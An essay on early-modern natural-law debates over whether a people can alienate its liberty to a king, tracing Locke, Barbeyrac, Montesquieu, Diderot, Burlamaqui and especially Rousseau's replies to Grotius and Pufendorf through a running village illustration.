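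According to Pufendorf, the tanner and the cooper belonged to one people before Sunday and still do on Monday. They owe the miller obedience, and he owes them care for their common safety. He would owe them this even if he had never mentioned the well. When he throws in the sheep, he wrongs them. They may plead with him, put up with it or move to the next valley, but they may not depose him. If they had made him king on condition that he consult them before rationing the water, he would have to consult them.

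Suppose the miller, who is now king, dies without naming a successor. Hobbes holds that every promise to obey has lapsed, so the tanner may take as much water as he can defend against the others. Pufendorf holds that the tanner still owes his neighbors the peace he promised them in the first covenant, and that they can meet to choose another king.

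## Objections raised between 1689 and 1755

Grotius and Pufendorf both started from the premise that a person can give up his own liberty, and inferred that a people can too. Most of their critics before 1755 attacked the premise. They asked what a person has that he can give away and what he could get in return, and they expected the answer to determine whether a people could give up its liberty.

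### Locke on a power nobody has

In the *Second Treatise*, published in 1689, Locke denied that a man can enslave himself by agreement. He used "slave" to mean someone whose master may kill him at will, and he argued that no man can hand over that power because it belongs to God. In section 135 he applied the same rule to governments. A legislature has only the power that the members of a society gave up when they formed it. None of them has a right to kill at will, so even together they cannot give a king that right.

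Grotius had asked why a people should not be able to enslave itself to a ruler if one man can enslave himself to a master. Locke answered that a man cannot enslave himself, but he meant a harsher slavery than Grotius did. In section 24 of the Second Treatise, he admitted that men in ancient Israel had sold themselves, though only into "drudgery". The master could not kill such a servant, and had to free a servant whose eye or tooth he knocked out. These rules come from the same chapter of Exodus that Grotius had cited, and Grotius used the word "slavery" for nearly the same condition.

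Olsthoorn and van Apeldoorn concluded in *'This Man is My Property'* that Locke's argument is less powerful than scholars commonly believe. In *The Value of Methodological Pluralism in the Study of Locke on Slavery* (2021), they point out that Pufendorf had already dismissed the objection in 1672, when he asked "who ever maintain'd, that Princes had a Right of destroying their People?" They also cite the English writer Thomas Rutherforth, who used Locke's premise to reach the opposite conclusion in 1754. Rutherforth argued that since nobody can give away a right to kill him, a master who rules by consent does not have that right, and a man may therefore consent to have a master.

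Waldmann (2021), in *Slavery and Absolutism in Locke's Two Treatises*, objects that Locke was answering Robert Filmer, not Grotius or Pufendorf. Filmer was an English royalist who derived the power of kings from God's grant to Adam. Supporters of Charles II published his writings in 1679 and 1680, during a struggle between king and parliament. On Waldmann's reading, the harsh picture of absolute rule is Filmer's, and Locke repeated it to make royalists look like extremists. If so, it would be unfair to call Locke's argument weak for failing to answer Grotius.

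Olsthoorn and van Apeldoorn reply that this argument makes little sense against Filmer. Filmer denied that any government begins in agreement, so he would have accepted that absolute government doesn't. They think Hobbes is a more likely target, because he gave a king chosen by consent the same rights as a conqueror. They also argue that the harsh picture was Locke's own, since he defended exactly this kind of rule over captives taken in a just war. In Locke's view, such a captive has forfeited his life by unjust aggression, and the victor may put off killing him and use his labor.

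Locke's account of the captive complicates his claim that a man cannot enslave himself. Waldmann notes that a man could start an unjust war in the hope of losing it and becoming a slave, which is hard to tell apart from enslaving himself. Ellerman (2024) describes the captive's position as a voluntary plea bargain and counts Locke among the writers who accepted slavery by contract. This reading is fair for drudgery but less fair for the captive, because Locke based the victor's power on forfeiture alone.

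The two sides disagree less about Grotius than they appear to. Waldmann accepts that Locke's book was of limited use for refuting Grotius or Pufendorf. Locke gave a good reason why a people cannot give their king the right to kill them at will, but Grotius had not claimed that they could.

Locke's other argument, in sections 90 and 91, does apply to them. People form a state so that someone with authority can judge their quarrels. An absolute prince and his subject have no such judge, so Locke concluded that the two are still in the state of nature, the condition of people who have no common government. The subject is worse off than in the ordinary state of nature, because he may not defend himself. Locke thought it safer to face 100,000 separate men than one man who commands 100,000. He compared people who accept an absolute ruler for protection from one another to people who guard against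 polecats and foxes but "think it Safety, to be devoured by Lions".

Grotius had already answered that appeals must stop somewhere. Locke wanted them to stop at an assembly whose members go home afterward and live under the laws they have made. The assembly would still have no judge above it, but its members would have a reason to be careful.

Locke also distinguished absolute power from arbitrary power. A sergeant may order a soldier to march up to the mouth of a cannon, and a general may hang him for refusing, but neither may take a penny from his pocket. Their power is absolute for the purpose of winning the war and does not extend beyond it. Pufendorf could have said much the same of his absolute king, who rules for the common safety. He and Locke disagreed about whether the people may act when they think the king has gone beyond that purpose.

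### Barbeyrac's notes

In his note to the passage where Grotius lets a people hand itself over to a ruler, Barbeyrac agreed that a people which submits to a king no longer holds sovereign power, because nobody can confer a power and still keep it. But he thought the people kept a right to take it back. Sometimes a people reserves this right in words, but even without an express reservation "there is always a tacit one", which takes effect when the ruler abuses his power in a way plainly contrary to the purpose for which he received it. A king does not forfeit his crown by his first mistake. Barbeyrac wrote that kings are human, and that peoples forgive a great many "crying Injustices" before they think of recovering their liberty.

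Louis XIV had driven Protestant families like Barbeyrac's out of France. According to *Rousseau, Pufendorf and the Eighteenth-Century Natural Law Tradition*, Barbeyrac used natural law to argue that citizens were justified in resisting Catholic sovereigns who denied them religious freedom, and that Protestant countries were justified in helping them.

Grotius had already excused resistance in extreme danger by guessing at what a people intended. Barbeyrac extended this method to all plain and serious abuse, which he held that a people always tacitly reserves the right to resist. But if that reservation is only a guess about what a people meant, a people can rule it out by declaring that it reserves nothing. Barbeyrac therefore needed a reason why no such declaration could work. He took one from Locke in a note to Pufendorf, where he wrote that a man who submits to a power that may use him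 as it likes sells his own life, which he does not own. Under this argument, as under Locke's, a people could still renounce every reservation except the one that protects its members' lives.

### Montesquieu on price

Montesquieu, a French judge and political writer, raised a different objection in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), Book XV, chapter 2. He argued that a man cannot sell himself, because a sale requires a price and everything the man owns goes to his master, including whatever the master has just paid. The seller therefore receives nothing, and there has been no sale. Roman slaves often had savings that their masters let them manage, but Montesquieu answered that these belonged to the master too. On this argument, the man in Grotius's example from Roman law, who lets someone sell him so that he can share the price, would lose his share as soon as he received it.

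Montesquieu's argument works well against a master who may take everything, but less well against Grotius's master, who owes his slave food for life and cannot take back what the slave has eaten. Montesquieu seems to have recognized the difference, because a few chapters later he approved of a mild servitude that a man chooses for his own benefit. Ellerman lists him beside Locke for this reason.

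The argument applies even less easily to a people that submits to a king. Grotius's subjects normally keep their goods and personal liberty, so they also keep much of what the king gives them in return, such as safety from invaders. In 1762, Rousseau examined what a king really gives his subjects.

Montesquieu also wrote that a citizen may not sell his liberty as if it were his alone, because it is part of the public liberty. This is a good reason why one citizen cannot sell himself without the others, but it does not apply when all the citizens act together. To that extent, it leaves the people in Grotius's argument freer to give up their liberty than the individual who sells himself into slavery.

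### Diderot's article of 1751

The argument from God's ownership appeared again in the *Encyclopédie*, a multivolume French reference work that Denis Diderot edited. In an article translated in *Encyclopedic Liberty*, Diderot traced all political authority to either violence or consent. He argued that authority based on violence lasts only while the ruler is stronger, and that his subjects have as much right to throw it off as he had to impose it. Consent gives a ruler only limited authority, because a man already belongs entirely to God and so "must not and cannot give himself entirely and without reserve to another man".

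Locke had said that God owns our lives, whereas Diderot said that God owns the whole person, and he worried more about the mind than the body. He wrote that an Englishman may serve his king on one knee, because kneeling means only what people have agreed it means. But he thought that letting another man's will be the sole and final reason for everything one does treats that man as a god, a crime that a slave might commit even if his master never laid a hand on him.

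Diderot's objection applies to a people that promises to obey every order. It mostly does not apply to Grotius's doctrine, because Grotius's subject must refuse to do what God forbids and so has not promised unlimited obedience.

Diderot was more direct in rejecting Grotius's view that some kings own their kingdoms outright. He held that the crown belongs to the nation, that princes have the use of it, and that the prince belongs to the state. In his view, a king may resign but may not give the crown to someone else without the nation's consent.

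Diderot wrote that the scepter of Louis XV would pass to his eldest son, and that neither the king nor the nation could prevent it, because that was a condition of their contract. The French would be free to make a new contract only if the whole royal family died out. So although Diderot objected to unlimited submission, he accepted that the French could be bound to one family for centuries.

Even so, the authorities suspended publication of the *Encyclopédie* in 1752, partly because of the article, which writers went on attacking for more than a decade. When publication resumed in 1753, the editors defended the article with arguments for limited government that the Parlement of Paris, the chief law court of France, had recently used against the crown.

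### Geneva

In Geneva, the question of what the people had given away was a practical one, because the answer decided who ran the city. In principle, all the citizens ruled through the general council. According to Korkman's *Burlamaqui and Natural Law* (2006), the twenty-five members of the small council were the main rulers in practice. A council of two hundred also took part in important decisions, and the general council had lost much of its influence.

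In 1707 the lawyer Pierre Fatio led a group of citizens who wanted the general council to meet regularly. Jean-Robert Chouet, replying for the magistrates, conceded that the assembled citizens were sovereign but argued that they had left the exercise of their power to the smaller councils. Fatio answered that a sovereign who never acts as one is imaginary. Later that year the government had him shot in prison.

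Chouet described the arrangement as something like delegation, since the citizens still owned the power. But they could not meet to take it back unless the magistrates called them together, so by Hobbes's test they were no longer a people, and it is hard to say how their position differed from that of a people that had alienated everything.

Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui (1694–1748) gave the magistrates a more learned defense. He came from one of the city's governing families, taught natural law at its academy and joined the small council in 1742. Korkman writes that he helped formulate the governing families' reply when the citizens accused the small council of usurping the general council's power.

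Burlamaqui held that every person has a natural right to pursue happiness and that the state exists to help him do it. His case for submitting to government did not depend on people selling themselves. He thought lawmakers should understand what makes people happy better than uneducated citizens do, so the best government is one run by the ablest. He found this in a mixed constitution like Geneva's, which the governing families called an "aristo-democracy". As Korkman explains it, the citizen's right to pursue his own happiness is inalienable, and he pursues that happiness by submitting to the expert decisions of the small council.

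In this theory a citizen never gives up his right, but he can no more use it than Grotius's subject can use the right he has given away. The argument also confuses wisdom with the right to rule. If the small council knew better than the watchmakers what would make Geneva happy, the watchmakers would be wise to follow its advice, but that would not mean they had lost the right to overrule it.

Burlamaqui, a Genevan councillor, drew heavily on Barbeyrac's translations. His *Principes du droit politique* appeared in 1751, after his death and four years before Rousseau's *Discourse*. His friends had assembled it from unfinished lecture notes, over the protests of his sister and daughter, and it contained long unattributed extracts from Grotius, Pufendorf and Barbeyrac.

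Korkman, drawing on Helena Rosenblatt's *Rousseau and Geneva* (1997), thinks this is why Rousseau was so hostile to Burlamaqui, and even to natural-law theory in general. *Rousseau, Pufendorf and the Eighteenth-Century Natural Law Tradition* describes a similar thesis, that Rousseau knew how Burlamaqui had reworked ideas Barbeyrac used to defend resistance into arguments against democracy. *Rousseau and the Representants* argues, though, that when Rousseau wrote on Genevan politics in the 1760s, he criticized the citizens' party's plans for democratic reform as well as the magistrates' usurpation, so he was not simply the party's spokesman.

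### Rousseau's reply to Pufendorf in 1755

Rousseau's *On the Origin of the Inequality of Mankind* (usually known as the *Discourse on Inequality*) gives a conjectural history of how people lost their independence. Property divides them into rich and poor, and they begin to fight. A rich man, who has the most to lose, then proposes that everyone unite under common laws. His neighbors agree, and all run "headlong to their chains, in hopes of securing their liberty". He has tricked them, but they have not knowingly given themselves to a master. They choose magistrates only later, when they find that people do not obey unenforced laws.

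Rousseau thought it absurd to suppose that peoples began under an absolute ruler. They wanted a chief to protect their lives, goods and liberty, so they would hardly have started by giving him all three. Grotius would have replied that this concerns what to presume, not what is lawful. But Grotius had also claimed that some peoples are better fitted to obey than to rule, and Rousseau had a better answer to that. An unbroken horse rears at the sight of the bridle, while a trained one puts up with the whip. The trained horse's patience comes from its training, so it is not evidence of what horses are like by nature. Likewise, living under kings may be what led the Cappadocians to say they could not live without one.

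Rousseau then made three replies to Pufendorf's claim that we can transfer our liberty to others by contract, as we transfer our property.

Rousseau's first objection is that what happens to goods no longer concerns the person who sold them, but how his liberty is used always does. If a tanner sells his horse and the buyer works it to death, the tanner loses nothing. If he sells himself, he must carry out his master's orders himself, and these may include burning down a cooper's shed. Rousseau concluded that nobody can expose himself to becoming "an instrument of crime" without sharing the guilt of the crimes he may have to commit.

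Hobbes had argued in *De Cive* that if a subject obeys a rightful ruler's order to sin, the sin belongs only to the ruler. This is hard to believe of the tanner holding the torch, at least if he knows the cooper has done no wrong. Pufendorf and Grotius had a more plausible defense, because they let a subject refuse a plainly wicked order. Rousseau's reply is therefore strongest against a promise to obey the master's every command. If the tanner promised to obey only what the master may rightly command, the reply shows only that he has taken a serious risk.

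Rousseau's reply about individuals applies to whole peoples better than Locke's does. Unlike someone who sells a horse, a people that gives its king the right to make war remains involved in how he uses it, because it still supplies the soldiers. If the war is unjust, its own members do the killing.

Rousseau's second reply is that people may dispose of property as they please because it is a human convention, whereas life and liberty are gifts of nature. He first calls it "at least doubtful" that anyone has a right to part with such gifts. He then argues more boldly that whoever gives up his liberty degrades his being, that nothing can compensate him for the loss, and that renouncing it at any price would offend both nature and reason.

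The contrast between convention and nature does little to support Rousseau's argument. Nature also gave the tanner his arms, and he may hire them out for the day. If people could give up only what they hold by convention, anyone who agrees with Locke that a man can come to own a field by his labor, before any convention exists, would have to conclude that he may never sell it. The argument depends on Rousseau's claim that liberty, unlike property, is essential to being human. That claim may well be true, but in 1755 he asserted it more than he argued for it. Even if true, it would rule out only the surrender of all one's liberty. In his own history, even prudent people give up part of their freedom to save the rest, as a wounded man lets a surgeon take off his arm.

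Rousseau's third reply is that a father cannot sell his children's liberty. Children inherit goods only through their father's right to them, so they cannot inherit a field he has sold. But they have their liberty because they are human, not because he passed it on, so it is not his to sell. Jurists who hold that a slave's child is born a slave have decided, in Rousseau's words, "that a man shall come into the world not a man". Montesquieu had already said that a man who cannot sell himself can still less sell his unborn child. Rousseau's argument is stronger because it holds even if a man can sell himself.

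This is the most damaging of the three replies to Grotius's doctrine about peoples. A slave's contract ends when he dies, but Grotius's people gives up its liberty for ever, and after about seventy years hardly anyone who took part is alive. Grotius could answer that a people stays the same while its members change, as a river does while its water flows, and that nations do keep treaties and pay debts made by earlier generations. But a debt takes part of what the next generation has, while this contract takes away its power to decide anything. Children born into such a people would have to lose at birth a liberty that, if Rousseau is right, no parent or assembly of parents ever owned.

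The argument applies not only to absolute monarchy but also to Diderot's contract, which obliged the French to accept Louis XV's son. Yet the argument does not show that the people who first submitted were free to change their minds. If villagers make the miller their king, the tanner's daughter may refuse to obey him when she comes of age, but the tanner, who voted for him, needs a different argument to justify refusing.

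### A contract without a judge

In the *Discourse*, Rousseau put off inquiring into the true nature of the founding agreement and said he would adopt "the common opinion" that it is a real contract between the people and the chiefs it chooses. In this account, the people first unites its wills and lays down fundamental laws, one of which fixes how magistrates are chosen and what they may do. The magistrates then promise to use their power only as the people intended, and the people promises to obey them within the laws. This is close to Pufendorf's second covenant, and Rousseau had rejected it by 1762.

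Rousseau argued in 1755 that a contract between a people and its magistrates cannot be irrevocable. No higher power exists to make either party keep its word, so each has to judge for itself whether the other has done so. Either may therefore withdraw when it finds that the other has broken the terms, or when the terms no longer suit it.

Rousseau's premise, that there is no judge between ruler and people, was an old one. Grotius and Hobbes had both used it in the ruler's favor. Rousseau in effect pointed out that it applies equally to both parties, so if the lack of a judge frees the king from the people, it should also free the people from the king.

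Rousseau claimed too much when he let either party leave the contract because its terms no longer suit it. Locke had written that two men who strike a bargain on a desert island are bound by it, even without a court to enforce it. If Locke was right, a contract can hold without a judge, and only a breach by one side releases the other. The right to leave after a breach is still enough to defeat Grotius's irrevocable transfer wherever the ruler has made promises and the people may decide whether he has kept them. It does not help a people whose ruler has promised nothing. Rousseau said only that such a contract, which binds one party and puts all the risk on that party, would be hard to prove valid.

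Rousseau also argued from abdication. Since everyone allows a king to resign, although he has all the power and advantages, he reasoned that the people, who suffer for the king's faults, must have a much better right to leave his rule. But if a king owns his authority as a creditor owns what he is owed, he can give it up, while his subjects cannot free themselves from it. A creditor may forgive a debt, but a debtor may not forgive his own, however much he suffers from it. Rousseau's argument works only if kingship is an office with duties, as it is in the contract he had just described. A king who resigns such an office gives up duties he owes, and it is fair to ask why his subjects may not do the same.

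Rousseau called the people's right to withdraw dangerous and wrote that it would cause endless quarrels. He thought governments needed a firmer basis than reason, and that religion had supplied one by making the ruler's authority sacred. In doing so, he believed, religion had prevented more bloodshed than fanaticism had caused. This is a reason for a people not to use the right, so it presupposes that the right exists.

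Rousseau wrote that when a ruler puts his own will in place of the laws, the contract dissolves, and he is master only while he is the strongest. Subjects who rise and kill their sultan, he argued, act as lawfully as the sultan did when he disposed of their lives the day before.

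## Rousseau in 1762 on why a gift of liberty is void

In 1755 Rousseau had said only that a contract which binds one side and puts all the risk on it would be hard to prove valid. In *The Social Contract* he called such a contract null. Most of his case is in Book I, chapter 4, *Slavery*. He complained there that Grotius used "plenty of ambiguous words" when he asked why a people may not do what one man can. Rousseau examined only one of these words, "alienate", which he defined as to give or to sell.

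Rousseau built the first half of the chapter on this definition. If a people sold its liberty, someone should be able to say what it received, and if it gave its liberty away, someone should be able to explain why. Rousseau thought nobody could do either, and he gave further reasons why the transfer would fail even if somebody could. In all, he made six arguments in a few paragraphs, some much better than others.

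### Right and fact

Grotius's evidence that a man may enslave himself was that Hebrew and Roman law allowed it. Two chapters before *Slavery*, Rousseau had objected to this kind of evidence, writing that Grotius's usual method was "constantly to establish right by fact" and that no method could be more favorable to tyrants. A law that allows slavery shows that masters kept slaves but does not show that they had a right to.

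The complaint is fair for much of what Grotius wrote, including his list of ancient towns that had belonged to other cities. Even Barbeyrac, in a note on some writers who said that kings rule by God's providence, remarked that the worst tyrants do too and that the question was "about Right, not Fact".

But Grotius had a reason for citing what nations do. If many peoples have long accepted a practice, that is some evidence that reasonable people can accept it. When he argued that war can be lawful, he began with nature and reason, and used the agreement of the wisest nations only to confirm the result.

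Rousseau's best answer to this is his reply to Aristotle, who had said that some people are slaves by nature. Rousseau agreed that anyone born in slavery is born for slavery, but he thought Aristotle had mistaken the effect for the cause. He wrote that slaves lose everything in their chains, "even the desire of escaping from them". If he was right, a people's acceptance of its master is poor evidence that it would have chosen him.

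### What a people sells itself for

Rousseau's argument from price has three premises:

1. A man who becomes a slave sells himself, at the least for his subsistence.
2. A people that does the same must also receive something.
3. A king does not feed his subjects. They feed him.

Rousseau concluded that the people had not sold anything, because it had received no payment. He added, quoting Rabelais, that kings do not live on nothing.

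Rousseau's argument is about peoples, and for the moment he let stand the claim that an individual can sell himself, because he wanted to show that the two cases differ. Grotius had defined perfect slavery as lifelong service in exchange for food. By that definition the slave gets something in return, so Rousseau could fairly ask what a people gets.

The difference between a master and a king is smaller than Rousseau made it seem. A slave on a farm grows the bread his master hands him, so in most years he feeds his master too. The master has a store to draw on when the harvest fails, but so do some kings. In Genesis, the Egyptians run out of money during a famine and offer Pharaoh their land and themselves in exchange for grain. Barbeyrac, summarizing the German jurist Christian Thomasius, wrote that there was hardly any other known case of a people expressly giving its king full ownership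 of the kingdom. Pharaoh seems to be feeding his subjects, but the grain he sold them came from their own harvests, which his officials had taken from them in the good years.

The Campanians are a harder case for Rousseau. When they surrendered to Rome, they expected Roman soldiers to defend them, and Capua had neither raised nor fed those soldiers. The argument from price therefore fails against a ruler who brings his own army or grain. But it still requires anyone who says that a people sold itself to name the price and show that the people wasn't already paying for it.

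Rousseau expected his opponents to answer that a people gets peace in exchange for its liberty, because a despot keeps his subjects from fighting one another. He granted that a despot does this, but asked what the subjects gain if the despot's wars, greed and ministers harm them more than their own quarrels would have.

Suppose the villagers lose two hundred days of work a year to quarrels over the well. Once the miller is king, he ends the quarrels, but he also taxes the villagers and sends their sons to fight the next valley, which takes six hundred days a year. They are now worse off, though they would be better off if he took only fifty. Whether they gain depends on the king, and even a very bad king shows only that the bargain was unwise. Grotius had already said that bad effects do not make a transfer unlawful.

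Rousseau came close to making a better argument. If peace is a term of the agreement, a king who starts wars for his own glory has broken the agreement, and his subjects have a complaint against him. If it isn't, they hoped for peace, but the king never owed it to them. So a defender of absolute monarchy who says the people receive peace in exchange for their liberty must accept that the king is bound by a condition, however well he behaves.

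Rousseau also doubted that peace is always worth having. "Tranquillity is found also in dungeons", he wrote, and the Greeks shut in the Cyclops's cave lived quietly while they waited to be eaten. Locke had used the same cave in the *Second Treatise*. These are good examples, but they do not show that peace is worth nothing. A man hunted by murderers might be glad of a locked cell, and a people in a civil war might be equally glad of a king. But the man would want to be let out once the murderers had gone, so his case does not support locking him in for ever.

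### A gift for nothing

If the people received nothing in return for its liberty, it must have given itself away. Rousseau wrote that a man who gives himself for nothing is out of his mind, so his act is null. To say that a whole people did this, he argued, is to imagine a people of madmen, and "madness creates no right". His argument depends on whether the king gives anything in return, not on whether he is good or bad.

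Rousseau inferred madness from the gift of liberty alone, so he needed to assume that no sane person would ever part with liberty for nothing. A judge who cancels a madwoman's gift of her house does so because of her state of mind. The gift may be a sign of madness, but generous people also give things away. Rousseau had stated something close to his assumption in chapter 2, where he wrote that people who are born free and equal alienate their liberty "only for their own advantage".

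Rousseau's claim that anyone who gives up his liberty for nothing is mad is too strong when applied to individuals. A rich man who enters a monastery and vows to obey his abbot for life may eat worse than he did at home. Rousseau might have called him mad, but most of the man's neighbors in 1762 would not have.

Rousseau's claim that such a gift is mad is also doubtful when applied to a people, because the majority can have a sane reason to vote for it. Of the village's fifty-five households, forty voted to make the miller king and fifteen voted against him. The forty gave away the liberty of the other fifteen along with their own, and they may have done so because they expected cheap flour from him.

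Few of Grotius's examples are gifts for nothing. The peoples he describes submit because they are starving or close to destruction. Later in the book, Rousseau wrote that everyone has a right to risk his life to preserve it, and that a man who jumps from a window to escape a fire is not guilty of suicide. By the same reasoning, the Campanians were not mad to give up their city to escape the Samnites.

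### Children who made no promise

Rousseau repeated his 1755 argument that a father cannot give away his children's liberty, even if he can give away his own. He added that, while they are too young to choose, their father may agree to conditions in their name for their safety and well-being. He concluded that an arbitrary government would be legitimate only if the people of each generation could accept or reject it, but that it then "would be no longer arbitrary".

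In this argument, Rousseau grants that a man may sell himself, so it applies only to peoples that try to bind their descendants. Even a kind king who feeds everybody needs the consent of people who came of age after the vote.

Grotius could have replied with an argument from Book II, where he held that a prince who gives up a crown does not wrong his unborn descendants, because nobody can have rights before he exists. By the same argument, the villagers who made the miller king took nothing from the tanner's granddaughter, who did not yet exist. But a prince's descendants can claim the crown only through him, whereas on Rousseau's view the granddaughter has her liberty because she is human. By the time the miller's heir demands her obedience, she exists and has that liberty, and her grandfather's promise is not enough reason to take it from her.

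Rousseau's last step is weaker. He says that a government is no longer arbitrary if each generation may reject it. Suppose villagers vote on their monarchy every thirty years, and a miller wins the vote in 1762. In 1770 he can still poison the village well, and nobody may stop him. His rule is arbitrary for almost the whole thirty years. Grotius counted the Roman dictator as sovereign during a six-month term, and he could have counted the miller as sovereign during a thirty-year one. Rousseau's argument that parents cannot give away their children's liberty rules out a permanent surrender, but it allows one that lasts until the next generation is ready to decide.

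### Liberty and duty

Rousseau wrote that to renounce liberty is to renounce being a man, and to give up "the rights of humanity and even its duties". In 1755 he had mostly asserted that liberty is essential to being human, but in 1762 he gave a reason. We praise or blame people for what they do freely, so taking all liberty from a man's will would take all morality from his acts. He concluded that renouncing liberty is incompatible with human nature.

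He was writing about individuals, and the argument applies whatever kind of master they have. The difficulty is that selling oneself does not take away one's will. If the tanner sells himself to the miller, and the miller orders him to burn down the cooper's shed, the tanner can still refuse, and the cooper will rightly blame him if he obeys. The tanner has signed away a right to decide but can still do so, and his acts are as moral or immoral as before.

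The argument works better if it starts from duties. Before the tanner sold himself, he had a duty to the cooper not to burn the cooper's shed. He cannot cancel that duty by an agreement with the miller, just as he cannot cancel a debt to the cooper by promising the miller not to pay it. A promise to obey every order would cover orders to break such duties, and that part of the promise is void.

In this form, the argument also applies to peoples. Grotius held that a republic that becomes a kingdom still owes its old debts, because it is still the same people. If the king orders the people to cheat its creditors, it cannot excuse itself by saying that it gave up the power to decide such things.

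But this makes only part of the promise void. A porter who promises to carry whatever his employer hands him must refuse stolen goods but must still carry the rest. To show that the whole promise is void, Rousseau needed to argue that a person must go on judging for himself even when his master orders nothing wrong. He seems to have believed this, but he didn't argue for it in the chapter.

### An agreement that binds one side

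Rousseau's remaining argument is about the form of the agreement. One party gets absolute authority and the other owes unlimited obedience, which he called "an empty and contradictory convention". His reasoning runs as follows:

1. Everything my slave has belongs to me, including any right he might claim.
2. If he had a right against me, it would be my own right against myself, which is meaningless.
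3. I therefore owe him nothing.
4. An agreement under which one party owes nothing, and gives nothing in exchange, is void.

This applies equally to a slave and to a people, however masters and kings behave. A master who feeds his slave well may be kind, but on these terms the food is a present, so the slave has no right to complain if the master stops providing it.

The first three steps are sound if the master's right covers everything. Hobbes had also concluded that a king owes his subjects nothing by contract, and was content with that result. The disagreement is over the fourth step. Grotius held that, by the law of nature, a promise made for nothing in return can be as valid as a gift. If the cooper promises his nephew a horse, he owes him the horse, even though the nephew owes him nothing.

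Rousseau wrote in Book II that our undertakings to the social body oblige us "only because they are mutual". This may be true of membership in a state, but it isn't true of every promise, as the cooper's promise of a horse to his nephew shows. Rousseau could have relied on the narrower point that someone who has been promised everything cannot break the agreement. The cooper promised one horse, so he may complain if his nephew takes two. If he had promised everything, nothing his nephew took could be too much. It is hard to see what such an agreement would give the nephew that force would not, apart from a claim that the cooper owes him submission.

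Rousseau's objection does not apply to Hobbes's version of submission, in which subjects promise one another to obey the king. A tanner, for example, agrees to obey in return for a cooper's agreement to do the same, so each gets something from the other. In Grotius's version, the people deals directly with its king, and the objection fits that arrangement much better.

### Conquest

Grotius and others also traced slavery to war. They held that the victor may kill his prisoner, so the prisoner may exchange his liberty for his life. Rousseau denied that the victor has any such right. He argued that war is a relation between states and that individuals are enemies only as soldiers, so a soldier who surrenders is a man again and nobody may kill him. A victor who spares him in exchange for his liberty is trading a life he has no right to take. Rousseau thought that even if the victor did have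 that right, a captive or a conquered people, however gently ruled, would owe obedience only as long as force compelled it, because such a bargain continues the war. This claim is less convincing than his claim that soldiers who surrender keep their right to live. A garrison that surrenders on a promise not to fight again also acts under threat, and if such promises weren't binding, victors would have less reason to accept surrenders.

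### Was Rousseau fair to Grotius?

Grotius wrote that a people may transfer the right to govern it. At the start of the chapter, Rousseau changed this to say that a people may alienate its liberty as a slave does. The difference matters most in his argument about what a people gets in return for its liberty. Rousseau's subjects hand over their persons and then their goods, and he cannot see what they have left to preserve. Grotius's subjects normally keep both, because they lose their civil liberty without becoming the property of a private master.

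The idea of alienating liberty predates Rousseau. *Alienating rights* (2023), a blog post, cites a passage in Book II where Grotius compares a binding promise to a transfer of ownership. The person who promises alienates either a thing or "some part of our liberty". When the tanner promises to mend a saddle by Friday, he has already alienated a little of his liberty in this sense.

The passage is awkward for Rousseau because, if people alienate their liberty in small pieces every week, he has to explain why they cannot alienate all of it. His arguments about duty and one-sided agreements suggest an answer. A man who gives up part of his liberty still has rights and duties, and can object when the other person asks for too much, while a man who gives up everything cannot. But this answer works only against a total surrender, and Grotius's slave does not surrender everything, because his master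 has no right over his life, as *'This Man is My Property'* explains.

Suppose the miller rules the village on similar terms. He owes every household its bread and may not kill anyone at will, but the villagers must otherwise obey him and his heirs forever. They get something in return for their liberty, so Rousseau cannot call them mad. The agreement isn't empty either, because the right to bread belongs to them and not to the miller. Rousseau's point about duty gives them a reason to refuse wicked orders, but Grotius already allowed that. It may still be a bad bargain, because the miller bakes the bread from their own grain. Whether peace under him is worth having depends on how he behaves.

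The argument about children applies as strongly to this miller as to a despot. Supplying bread does not give him a right to the obedience of people who never agreed to serve him in exchange for it.

Rousseau ended the chapter with a parody of the agreement, in which the master tells the slave, "I shall keep it as long as I like". The parody also fits the milder miller fairly well. He owes the villagers bread, but on Grotius's principles no human judge can rule that he has failed to deliver it. If he bakes half loaves and calls them whole, the villagers may complain but may not depose him. Grotius would say that the miller has still wronged them and must answer to God, which is more than Rousseau's slave has, but this does not get the villagers the bread they are owed.

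Rousseau's harsher picture of the subject as a slave does largely fit one case in Grotius, where a conqueror rules a people mainly for his own benefit. But Rousseau was unfair to write as if Grotius thought every absolute king was like this.

### Rousseau's own total alienation

Two chapters after attacking Grotius, Rousseau described his own founding agreement as the "total alienation of each associate, together with all his rights", to the community. This sounds like the kind of surrender he had just called void.

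Rousseau thought the social contract differed from a people's surrender to a ruler because everyone makes the same surrender to everyone else. Each member gains the same right over the others that he gives them over himself, and the common force protects what he has. Rousseau therefore denied that the members really renounce anything, and called the agreement "an advantageous exchange". The contract also leaves children freer than surrender to a ruler would. In his view no fundamental law can bind the people as a body, not even the social contract, so children grow up to join an assembly that can change whatever their fathers voted for.

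The agreement is harder to defend against Rousseau's argument about one-sided agreements. He admitted that the community alone judges how much of each member's liberty it needs. A villager whom the others always outvote may therefore have as little protection as one of the miller's subjects. Rousseau's safeguard was that a law must apply to everyone, so that voters bear any burden they impose. This would stop the village from taxing only the tanner, but the village could still forbid everyone to wash hides in the stream, which would ruin the tanner and harm nobody else.

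### The complaint about motives

In Book II, chapter 2, Rousseau wrote that the learned Grotius and Barbeyrac tied themselves up in sophistries because they feared offending "the interests they have to conciliate". Grotius was courting Louis XIII. Barbeyrac had dedicated his translation of Grotius to George I of England, who owed his throne to the revolution that replaced James II with William of Orange. According to Rousseau, Barbeyrac called the expulsion of James an abdication to avoid calling William a usurper. Rousseau added that the people give out no embassies, professorships or pensions. Grotius later became Sweden's ambassador to France, and Barbeyrac was a professor of law.

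Rousseau's charge against Barbeyrac is weak, because Barbeyrac could have defended William without pretending that James had abdicated. He only had to apply his own principle of a tacitly reserved right to take power back. Rousseau had better grounds for calling him cautious, since Barbeyrac said in his note on that right that he wanted principles that would favor neither tyranny nor rebellion.

Grotius had made a similar accusation himself. Just before discussing who holds supreme power, he complained that the learned men of his age had confused the question by writing to suit "the present Interest of the Affairs" of their own countries.

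## Rousseau in 1762 on how a people exists before its king

Rousseau began Book I, chapter 5, of *The Social Contract* by saying that even if everything he had argued about slavery were wrong, the friends of despotism "would be no better off". Grotius had said that a people can give itself to a king. Rousseau replied that something must have made it a people before it could do so.

### A master and his slaves

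Suppose a miller enslaves fifty-five households one at a time. Rousseau would see only a master and his slaves, "an aggregation, but not an association". A cooper among them would owe the miller his labor but would owe the other households nothing. The miller's interest would remain that of a private man even if he had enslaved half the world. When he died, Rousseau says, his empire would fall apart like an oak that fire has turned to ashes.

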